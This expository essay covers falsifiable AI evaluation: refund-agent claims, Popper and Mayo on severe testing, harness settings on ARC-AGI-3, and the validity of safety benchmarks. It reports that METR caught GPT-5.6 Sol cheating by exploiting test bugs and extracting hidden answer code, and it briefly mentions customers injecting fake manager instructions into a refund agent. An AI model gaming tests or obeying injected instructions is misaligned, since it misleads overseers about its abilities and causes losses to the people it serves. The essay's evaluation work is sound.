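# Falsifiable Evaluation of AI Systems: From Reliability Claims to Release Decisions

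## What a falsifiable claim about an AI system is, and who relies on it

A claim about an AI system is falsifiable when someone has said, before any testing, which result would show it to be wrong. Many of the claims companies make about their AI products in marketing pages, contracts and safety reports do not specify such a result. One example is "Our agent is safe", where an agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software as well as producing text. A shop might make this claim about a language model it has connected to its order system to answer complaints and pay refunds. If the agent then pays a customer who had no right to the money, the shop can reply that the sum was small, that the customer lied, or that it meant something else by "safe". It would be much harder to defend the claim "Fewer than 1 task in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised refund" in this way, because someone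 can run tasks and count the unauthorised refunds.

This counting is called an evaluation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes evaluation as building instruments that make a system's behaviour observable and comparable over time. It also quotes a narrower definition, in which evaluations give early warning that a model is nearing a dangerous capability. That definition suits a test of whether a model can help with weapons, but it fits a refund agent poorly. The paper separates evaluation from risk assessment, in which people work out in advance which harms could happen, how bad they would be and how much harm the organisation will accept. So the limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from the shop's risk assessment, and the evaluation tests whether the agent stays within it.

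### The model, the system, and what the system tends to do

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The shop's customers use a system, which consists of the model, its instructions, the refund policy, the order database, the payment tool and its permissions, and any employee who approves large sums. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, even though no single component appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. If the shop rewrites the prompt or swaps the model, it has to retest whatever the change affects. A model developer's test score also can't replace a test of the shop's agent.

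What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do. The agent may be able to apply the refund policy correctly to every kind of complaint and still pay out wrongly one time in fifty when a customer insists. The refund claim is about this tendency. Average accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) measures capability, according to Pan and colleagues. It does not measure how likely the system is to perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it. For dangerous abilities, however, evaluators want to know whether the system can do the thing at all, and a low rate in ordinary use is little comfort.

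### One counterexample against any number of passes

The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who made it the mark of a scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he started from a contrast between Einstein and Freud. Relativity implied that light bends near massive bodies, which the older physics made very improbable, and failure to observe the bending would have refuted the theory. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis. The contrast rests on a logical asymmetry: no experience can verify a universal statement, since the next case may differ, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. "The agent never pays an unauthorised refund" is a universal statement. The shop may keep the claim provisionally until an unauthorised refund disproves it, but even a million clean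 tasks would not prove it.

Popper added that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". In an evaluation, this means writing down the refuting result before testing. The refuting result is the observation that would show the claim to be false. Popper used Marxism as a warning. In his view, it began with testable predictions but stopped being scientific when its followers added assumptions to rescue the ones that failed. A vendor who narrows the meaning of "safe" after each bad refund does much the same.

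Popper recognised that falsification is less clear-cut in practice than in logic, because an apparent counterexample may be a measurement error. Testing has to stop at some point, and it stops when people agree to accept an observation. He compared this agreement to a jury's verdict, which follows rules but can still be overturned. In the shop, a person or a grading program has to decide whether a particular refund was unauthorised, and either may misapply the policy.

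A larger difficulty is that "never" is too strong a claim for almost any useful agent, so the shop claims a rate instead. With a rate, the asymmetry seems to disappear. One bad refund does not contradict "fewer than 1 in 1,000". Ten bad refunds in a thousand tasks do not logically contradict it either, because an agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 could produce them by bad luck, though the chance is about one in nine million. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) reports the general objection that a random sample is logically consistent with every statistical hypothesis under consideration, so falsification does not apply. Popper answered that people must decide to treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out, but he was unwilling to set a particular threshold. Statisticians have since proposed several conventions, all somewhat arbitrary.

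Genin's way round this is to ask first which hypotheses are falsifiable at all. On one of the definitions in the paper, a hypothesis qualifies if, for every error limit α above zero, there is a testing method with two features:

- at every sample size, the chance that the method reaches a false conclusion is at most α;
- as the sample grows, the chance that the method rejects the hypothesis approaches 1 if the hypothesis is false, and only then.

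When the test does not reject, the tester suspends judgement and does not declare the hypothesis true. Genin proves that several rival definitions, from permissive to strict, pick out the same hypotheses. People who disagree about where to draw the line can therefore still agree on which claims are open to test. A ceiling on a refund rate is one of them. (Strictly, "at most 1 in 1,000" qualifies and "fewer than 1 in 1,000" does not, because no amount of testing separates an agent at exactly the limit from one a hair below it. Nobody running a shop needs to care.)

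A decision rule answers the objection. Before testing, the shop writes down how many tasks it will run and how many unauthorised refunds will make it give up the claim. The value that separates a pass from a fail is the pass mark. Refutation then depends on a rule that people have committed to and that has a known chance of being mistaken, which seems to be the strongest refutation possible for a claim about a rate.

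The rule can pass an agent that does not meet the claim (a false pass), and the shop then loses money. It can also fail an agent that does meet the claim (a false fail), and the engineers then spend weeks repairing something that worked. With a fixed set of tasks, a stricter pass mark makes false passes rarer and false fails more common.

### Severe tests

A rule fixed beforehand can still be weak. For example, the shop could promise to withdraw its claim if the agent fails on any of five easy complaints. *Severe Testing*, by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), adds a requirement. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and if, with high probability, the claim would not have passed so well were it false. A test that meets the second condition is called severe, regardless of how bad the harm is. Suppose the agent handles 100 tasks without a bad refund. An agent that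 fails on 1% of tasks on average, ten times the limit, would produce the same clean record about 37% of the time, so the record is weak evidence. A clean record over 10,000 tasks would also be weak evidence if every customer were polite, honest and had a valid receipt.

Mayo also warns against testing a claim only by comparison with a bad alternative. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" but is almost no evidence that 90% of swans are white. Evaluation reports often contain the same mistake. A new agent may pay far fewer wrong refunds than last year's agent and still have a wrong-refund rate of 1 in 200.

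How the testers behave also matters. *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), an excerpt from Mayo's book on severe testing, quotes the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who had published fictitious data. The committee held that research must give facts that might refute a hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it. It named repeating an experiment "until it works as desired" as a violation, and a team that reruns its test suite until it gets a clean run commits the same one.

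Some statisticians think none of this should count once the data are in. Mayo is answering van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who measure evidence by how probable the data are under each of two rival hypotheses. On that measure, it makes no difference whether the team fixed the number of tasks in advance or stopped when the results looked good. I think the people who decide on release don't have to settle this dispute, because they will put one version after another through the same procedure and need to know how often it lets a bad one through. That frequency is the kind of error probability Mayo insists on. Rubin (2025) gives a reason for care in citing Mayo and Popper together. Preregistration, which means publishing hypotheses and analyses in advance, may help outsiders judge severity in Mayo's sense, but in Rubin's view it does not help in Popper's theory-centred approach. The refund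 claim comes from a limit the shop has chosen, not from a theory, so Mayo's approach fits it better.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test of this kind for algorithms that score people. It checks whether an algorithm predicts the intended outcome, such as success on a course, better than something it should not predict, such as an applicant's race. The test assumes that the flaw is present and passes the algorithm only when the data provide clear evidence that it isn't. In the paper's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. The race result leaves the algorithm's validity unestablished but does not prove the flaw. The shop faces the same choice of what to assume. It can presume that the agent meets the limit until enough failures show otherwise, or presume that it doesn't until the evidence rules out a failure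 rate above the limit. With few tasks, the two policies can give opposite verdicts on the same data.

### What the engineer and the release committee do with the claim

The refund claim describes what engineers call reliability. Pan and colleagues define the reliability of an AI system as its dependable performance of an intended function, over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. In their view, a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure includes wrong answers, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and, for generative systems, even correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. They consider an agent to have behaved reliably when it detects that its information is incomplete and hands the case to a person.

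By this standard the refund sentence is incomplete because it doesn't specify the version of the agent, the customers or the period. But it is already far more useful than "our agent is safe", which gives an engineer no way to tell whether she has finished testing. She can test the refund sentence by collecting complaints, running the agent on them, checking each payment against the policy and studying the record of every task that went wrong. After a change to the prompt, she can run the same complaints again to see whether the agent got worse.

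The release committee, meaning whoever answers for the agent once it is live, can use the sentence as a condition. At 20,000 tasks a month, a rate under 1 in 1,000 means fewer than 20 unauthorised refunds a month on average, and the committee can estimate what those would cost. It can release the agent if it passes the test, cap the size of refunds if the result is unclear, and withdraw the agent if the live rate rises above the limit. El Filali and Bedar also see evaluation as the step that ties an organisation's limits to decisions on deployment, rollback and escalation. If the engineer had said only that the agent was "safe", the committee could do little more than decide whether to trust the engineer.

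### Two calls for better evidence

Researchers have complained for some time that AI evaluation falls short of this. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for a science of evaluation, with theories stated as testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that carry over to real use. Drawing on fields such as car safety and medicine, they recommend measuring performance in real conditions, continuing to refine the measures, and funding institutions to do the work. They use vaccines to show why testing before release is not enough. Reports collected after the COVID-19 vaccines were in use helped doctors find cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and led to adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, they cite a survey in which, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative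 AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

Their case rests on historical analogy, which they concede is weaker in one respect. Drugs and cars have fairly definite purposes, but developers design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. The refund agent is an easy case because its job is narrow. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended function, so anyone who wants a falsifiable claim about one has to pick a use first.

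Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, come at the matter from the committee's side. They treat governance as a problem of evidence: organisations often cannot say whether they know enough to deploy a system, pause it or go on paying for it. In their example two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs each time a clinician overrides it and keeps records that an outsider could audit. The other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision to deploy and the second cannot, although the model is identical. Srivastava and Sah list six properties that a system needs before anyone can govern it on good evidence, here applied to the refund agent:

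- Observability: the logs record each refund and whether the customer had a right to it.
- Attributability: the shop can separate the agent's effect from other causes, such as a change in the season or the staff.
- Intervenability: staff can switch the agent off, lower its refund limit or restore an earlier version.
- Verifiability: an independent party can inspect the records and reproduce the analysis.
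- Calibration: when the team reports 90% confidence, it turns out to be right about 90% of the time.
- Temporal validity: the evidence still applies to the present agent, customers and policy.

They regard calibration and temporal validity as the most neglected of these. They also divide the work among the people who produce evidence, the people who verify it, and the board or committee that sets the threshold, so that no single group controls all of it.

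Srivastava and Sah's rule is to take decision D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where Conf(D | E) is the confidence that evidence E warrants the decision and τ(D) is a threshold that the organisation must set in advance and that rises with the stakes. Setting the threshold in advance applies Popper's demand on theories to decisions. They score decisions rather than claims, partly to avoid putting probabilities on claims whose terms people dispute. Their paper is conceptual and contains no trial of the rule. It also prescribes no single way of calculating Conf, so a committee that adopted the rule would still need a confidence value to compare with its threshold. For the refund agent, the obvious basis for that value is a count of unauthorised refunds against a limit.

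## Write the claim so that a result could refute it

A count of unauthorised refunds settles nothing until the shop has said which agent it means, what it will count and out of how many tasks. Suppose the agent may refund up to 100 dollars without asking an employee, and its engineers have to tell the release committee how often it pays out money it shouldn't. Their first draft might read:

> The refund agent is 99.9% accurate.

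The figure is less testable than it looks because "accurate" covers two very different mistakes. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund can complain and get the money later, but money paid out on an invalid request is gone. The percentage also depends on which conversations are counted. If four in five conversations are about delivery dates and the rest are refund requests, an agent that handles the delivery questions perfectly can wrongly pay 1 refund request in 200 and still be 99.9% accurate overall.

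A second draft is better:

> In normal use, fewer than 1 refund request in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised refund.

This draft includes a failure, a rate and a denominator, but "normal use" is too vague. After a bad week, the shop can always find something abnormal to blame, such as unusually pushy customers or the Christmas rush. The draft also doesn't specify a version or period, so the engineers can blame any bad result on a version they have since replaced.

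The finished claim has eight parts.

| Part | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| System version | Build 3.2: this model version, prompt, refund policy, order database and payment tool |
| Function | Decide refund requests and pay them, up to 100 dollars without approval |
| Operating conditions | Requests like last quarter's |
| Failure | The agent pays money that the written policy did not allow on the facts in the order record, or more than 100 dollars on one order without approval |
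| Rate | Fewer than 1 task in 1,000, where a task is one refund request from first message to closed case |
| Period | 90 days from release |
| Refuting result | More unauthorised refunds than the pass mark allows, in a test whose size and pass mark the shop fixes before the first run |
| Consequence | An employee approves every refund until a new version passes the same test |

Specifying the version is harder than it looks, because the shop probably rents its model from another company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that these suppliers may update a model without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the configuration it tested. The shop should ask for a dated model version that the supplier won't change, and treat the claim as lapsed if the supplier changes that version anyway.

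Pan and colleagues want a claim's operating conditions to cover the intended users, the range of inputs, the assumptions about tools, the changes the team expects over time and the adversarial conditions. "Requests like last quarter's" leaves out adversarial conditions if employees answered those requests, because nobody was then trying to fool a language model, for instance by pasting in a fake instruction from the shop's manager. Some customers will try this once they know they are dealing with an agent. The shop needs a separate claim about such attempts, with its own test, and should write down that the present claim excludes them.

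The definition of failure also has to cover awkward cases before they occur. Two payments of 80 dollars on one order could get around a per-payment limit, which is why the table uses the wording "on one order". A convincing forged receipt is a harder case. Under this wording, the payment counts as unauthorised if the order record shows no such purchase, even though the receipt might have fooled an employee too. Someone could reasonably choose the opposite rule, as long as they choose it before seeing how many forged receipts turn up.

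Before release the claim is a forecast, which the shop tests on a sample of requests, but after 90 days the shop can check it against every task in that period. At 20,000 tasks a month there will have been about 60,000, and if the shop checks every refund and finds 60 unauthorised ones, the claim is false without any statistics. The committee can also work out the financial loss the claim allows. If the payment tool enforces the 100-dollar cap on each task, fewer than 60 tasks with unauthorised refunds cost less than 6,000 dollars.

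### What would refute each kind of claim

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They sort the claims in these cases into kinds, and each kind needs a different result to refute it. The refund examples here are invented to match these kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
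|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The agent is acceptably safe for handling refunds. | Nothing, until someone spells out "acceptably safe" in narrower claims |
| Comparative | The agent pays no more unauthorised refunds than our staff did. | A rate above the staff's by more than a margin fixed beforehand |
| Constrained | The agent follows the policy on written requests in English. | A breach on such a request; a breach on a phone call doesn't count |
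| Capability-limited | The agent cannot pay more than 100 dollars without approval. | One such payment |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 task in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised refund. | More unauthorised refunds than the pass mark allows |

Lee and colleagues intend the kinds to overlap. The shop's claim, for example, is a threshold claim with constraints. Lee and colleagues treat an absolute claim as a placeholder for more specific ones, which seems right because "acceptably safe" works as the title of a file of evidence but is too vague to test.

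Comparative claims are easy to get wrong. Lee and colleagues found that authors often claim "no worse than" some baseline without saying how well anyone had checked the baseline or how much worse would be too much. Their remedy is the non-inferiority test, which comes from medical statistics. The tester fixes a margin δ in advance, and the claim passes only if the data show, with a stated confidence, that the new system is worse by no more than δ.

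The paper's own case study shows how much depends on δ, the acceptance limit. In a government pilot, a language model replaced one of the two people who score each supplier's bid. The claim was that the new arrangement is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-model pairs 2.8% of the time, a difference of less than one bid. The limit was 5%, and the paper applies it both to the difference between the two rates and to the new pairs' own rate. The new pairs could therefore have passed with a rate of 8% under the first reading or 5% under the second. Both are clearly worse than the old arrangement's 3.0%, so this test could hardly have refuted "at least as reliable".

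Threshold claims become difficult when there are several thresholds. The shop may also want the agent to refuse fewer than 1 in 50 valid requests, and an agent could meet one limit but miss the other. Lee and colleagues ask that the claim include the rule for combining the results. The simplest rule for the shop is that the agent must meet both limits.

A capability-limited claim rests either on something outside the model that stops the action, or on the model being unable or unwilling to do it. If the payment tool rejects every sum above 100 dollars, an engineer can read the code that enforces the limit and try to get around it. If the only barrier is a sentence in the prompt, the shop is relying on the model to obey it every time, whatever the customer writes.

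### "It can" and "it cannot"

One success is enough to prove that a system can do something. If a tester gets the agent to pay 150 dollars without approval, she has shown that it can. The claim that it cannot covers every customer, every wording and every sequence of messages. By Popper's asymmetry, a single such payment would refute that claim, but no number of failed attempts could prove it. This makes it harder to argue that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

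A model that appears unable to do a task can sometimes do it after a change of settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. In one of the games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran its model GPT-5.6 Sol with a different harness, the software that passes inputs to a model and manages what it remembers. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages. The model then solved all six levels of that game, and its score across the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

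OpenAI made these changes after seeing scores it didn't like, and it had an obvious interest in better ones. The six solved levels still refute the claim that the model cannot solve the game, however OpenAI came to try that set-up. But its motive and timing matter a great deal for ranking models, because OpenAI chose the settings to suit its own model.

A success also proves only what the system did with the help it had. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a game environment with a harness built for it by hand, and 0% in an unfamiliar environment. The first score shows that the model can play that game with that harness. It doesn't support the claim that the model can work out new games, though the 0% doesn't prove that it can't.

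Nobody can prove that a model cannot do something, so a useful claim of inability includes how hard people tried to make it do so. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to get a model to show the most it can do. The shop might claim that two experienced testers, free to send any message and upload any file, will not get more than 100 dollars out of the agent in 40 hours. One payment above that amount would refute this claim too, but the claim can also turn out to be true. The committee can then ask whether a thief would try harder than the testers did.

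### Fix the scoring and the set-up first

The same runs can support opposite verdicts if the scoring rule has not been fixed. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts as cheating any exploitation of a bug in the test environment or use of a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

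METR's standing rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If OpenAI had promised to release the model only if its time horizon was under 24 hours, then on these estimates the model would have passed under the standing rule and failed under either alternative. Anyone who could choose the rule after seeing the results could therefore have decided whether the model passed.

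Setting a rule in advance didn't make the measurement reliable, however. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the hypothetical limit of 24. Leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval for that estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of the three values as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

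The shop could have a small version of this problem if its test database contains a column that marks each request as valid or invalid. The agent may find the column and look up the answer, which it won't be able to do when real customers write in. The shop should decide beforehand to count any task in which this happens as a failure, and then remove the column.

The set-up can change a result as much as the scoring can. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations,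 much as OpenAI had done in July. With the adapter and the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness.

Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter is closer to what customers get when they build on OpenAI's own tools. The error is to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

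ARC Prize has since added both harnesses to its written testing policy, with separate labels. The policy also commits it to publishing each model's configuration and to using a single run rather than an average. Someone still needs to enforce the policy, because it caps the cost of a run at $10,000 and every Astra run in ARC Prize's own table cost more than $17,000.

For the refund claim, the system version includes the harness, which is the shop's software that controls what the agent remembers from one message to the next. A customer who asks for a refund five times may get a different answer if the agent has forgotten the first four refusals, so the engineers should run the test through that software.

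### Commit to the decision before the runs

Pre-registration usually covers hypotheses and analyses. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) also pre-registered the decision that would follow. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, they tested whether an agent that repairs computer systems did better when it could look up reports on past incidents. They deliberately caused faults in a cluster, a group of computers on which Kubernetes software runs programs, and scored the agent from 0 to 1 for noticing the fault, diagnosing it, fixing it and causing no new damage.

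Their bold hypothesis was that the agent's score would keep rising as the collection of reports grew, across different kinds of fault, and by enough to justify maintaining the collection. Before any run, they wrote down what they would do after each possible outcome on three faults.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Significant improvement on 2 of the 3 faults | Continue as planned and treat the method as confirmed |
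| Significant on 1 of 3, the others positive but not significant | Release a limited version and put off the larger investment |
| No effect, or a negative one, across all three together | Move the investment elsewhere |

They then ran two sets of tests, which together refuted the bold hypothesis. In the first, the agent attempted each of the three faults 20 times with the reports and 20 times without, for 120 runs in all. The reports raised the score by a statistically significant 0.058 on a missing password key. They also raised it by 0.091 on a processor limit, but that gain was not significant, and they lowered it by 0.032 on a faulty health check. The average gain across the three faults was 0.039, which was not significant either. The second set, of 360 runs, varied how many reports the agent could draw on. For the processor fault, the average score was lower with reports than without,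 regardless of how many were available.

Some earlier, more favorable results also proved unreliable. Records from live use had suggested a 19% improvement, but the agent found relevant reports mainly when it had solved a similar problem before, so those cases were easier to begin with. The team would probably have published the 19% figure without the controlled test. Three-run trials had shown a gain of 0.17 on the processor fault, but with 40 runs on each side, the result was a loss of 0.031.

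Odmark and colleagues place their result in the middle row and accept its decision. The result fits that row less well than they suggest, because the row requires the other two faults to show positive effects, and one was negative. The bottom row, which leads to a different decision, fits about as well, since many researchers would call a gain that isn't significant "no effect". So they still had some freedom to choose a decision after seeing the data, which the table was meant to prevent. Every possible result must fall in exactly one row of such a table. The shop can manage this easily because it is counting unauthorised refunds. It releases the system if there are at most *a*, releases it with a 20-dollar cap if there are from *a* + 1 to *b*, and withholds it if there are more than *b*. It has to work out *a* and *b* from the number of test tasks and how often it can tolerate a wrong verdict.

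The shop also needs a rule for excluding runs. Odmark and colleagues labelled a run a framework error if their own test software broke before the agent could act, and left it out of the results. A refund test needs the same label for runs in which the payment tool crashes, and the label needs to be defined before the test begins. Otherwise the engineers will look for technical faults mainly in the runs that went badly.

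The practice cost little. The three researchers estimate that the three experiments, including the 40-run repeats, took about 45 hours of running time and between 270 and 540 dollars in model fees. The larger drawback, which they accept, is that a fixed table sometimes leaves them with a weaker published claim than they could have made by choosing the framing afterwards. This will matter more to a company with a launch date than to three researchers, and the company's outside readers have less reason to trust it. If the shop sends a dated copy of its table to someone outside the team before testing, the committee doesn't have to take the engineers' word that the table came before the results.

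### Checking someone else's claim

Often a company has already announced the claim, and the reader can only compare it with the test behind it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces this comparison to three questions: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match?

The brief separates a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. If a model gets its sums right, that may support "this model can be used as a calculator", but it is poor evidence for "this model is intelligent". One of the brief's real examples is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results companies use to support broad claims about reasoning. The brief finds the fault in how people interpret and market the scores, and a better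 benchmark would not cure that. (Whether a test measures the property it is said to measure is a question of construct validity.)

Astra's launch is a good exercise for the three questions. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn whatever a person can, based on the 99.9% score. The test was a set of puzzle games with fixed rules and definite goals, played through a harness with OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize, which built the test, calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The score supports a strong claim about learning unfamiliar games of this type, but the AGI claim goes well beyond that.

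The shop will need the same questions if it buys its agent instead of building one. A vendor may say that its agent "understands refund policies" and cite a score of 96% on a multiple-choice test of consumer law. Understanding is a construct, and the test measures knowledge of the law. The shop can't learn from either how often the agent gives a refund to a persistent customer who isn't entitled to one. The shop would do better to send the vendor the eight-part claim and ask which result the vendor would accept as refuting it.

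## Check that the test would expose a false claim

An agent's pass can be worthless even if the shop has fixed the claim, the pass mark and the decisions. The test may have measured something other than unauthorised refunds, such as how well the agent recites the refund policy. It may also have measured unauthorised refunds under conditions so easy that an agent with a serious flaw would have passed. The shop can look for both faults before testing the agent. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations need this kind of scrutiny because they are experiments like any other.

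### Does the test measure what the claim is about?

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity (whether a test measures what it is said to measure) for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to benchmarks for language models and split it into narrower questions that also apply to the refund test. The requests should cover every part of the policy, including late returns and duplicate claims (content validity). They should resemble what customers write (ecological validity), and the failure rate in the test should be close to the rate after release (predictive validity). The result should also agree more closely with other measures of the same thing, such as an audit of past refunds, than with measures of something else, such as the agent's politeness.

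To find out how often benchmark designers deal with such questions, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, most of them published between 2020 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

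These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only published research, so it can't show how well companies design their internal tests.

Some of the faults are easy to miss. The AIME, a school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it does with large numbers, which are hard for language models. The shop would make the same mistake if it took its test requests from the staff training manual, where every customer gives an order number and makes only one complaint. A test can also measure an extra skill by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format such as JSON, and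 a model can get the answer right but still fail on the format. If the refund agent has to record each refusal on a form, the shop should check that it isn't counting refusals as payments when the form is badly completed.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked validity by comparing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and ranked the models on each one. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings should be roughly the same, and less similar to the ranking from a reasoning benchmark.

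The safety benchmarks often failed the first part of this check because rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept were only weakly correlated. Capability benchmarks failed the second part because rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test were often as similar as rankings on two tests of the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple choice, produced more similar rankings than benchmarks on the same subject.

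A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues note that two benchmarks may define a concept in different but reasonable ways, and that there is rarely a validated benchmark to compare them with. More worryingly, they found that accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so they may be presenting a gain in reasoning as a reduction in bias.

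### One score, several behaviours

A single score can also combine behaviours that vary separately. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of five safety benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including fraud, violence and harassment. The suite reports one average per model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audited the suite to examine whether it measures one property, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

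Four of the five datasets could plausibly measure this. On three of them, the average pass rate across the suite's models was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Such a dataset is nearly useless for ranking current models. It could support a threshold claim, but only if someone has shown that a current model with a real flaw would fail it.

The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simple form, the chance that model *i* passes item *j* is

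σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)),

where θ_i is the model's strength, b_j is the item's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If a single tendency to refuse lies behind the score, one strength per model should be enough to predict which items it passes.

The researchers hid a fifth of the responses of 81 AI models to 398 items, fitted the statistical models to the rest, and tried to predict the hidden responses. The best version with a single strength for each AI model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. Another version used three strengths: one for direct requests, one for requests set in a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 77% and predicted better on all five splits of the data.

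The copyright items differed most from the others. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's result on them depends mostly on which texts it memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it recognises a request as harmful. The case for splitting the other two groups is weaker, because without the copyright items, two strengths predicted only about one percentage point better than one.

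The mixture affects comparisons between companies. Among models with the same overall strength, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed noticeably on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three groups separately, they found only one such item. They warn that this doesn't rule out real differences between the companies. The sample included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and two language models did the grading.

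The shop should therefore report its failures by type. Two agents may each pay 5 unauthorised refunds in 10,000 requests, one always on late returns and the other always on forged receipts. The shop can correct the late refunds with a date check, but a fraudster who discovers that a forged receipt works will submit more of them.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A test can cover the right behaviour and still score it wrongly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects and grades each solution by running software tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores rather than lowering them. On SWE-bench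 Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. If no correct solution can pass those tasks, a model that solves problems legitimately can't score much above 70%, and a higher score would need an explanation.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models failed them, so the audit was likely to find tests that are too strict. Tests that accept bad solutions would mostly be among the problems that models solve. Checks of the refund test are likely to have the same bias, because engineers tend to check the answer key when their agent fails a task. They should check an equal number of tasks that the agent passed, since those are the only tasks that can contain false passes.

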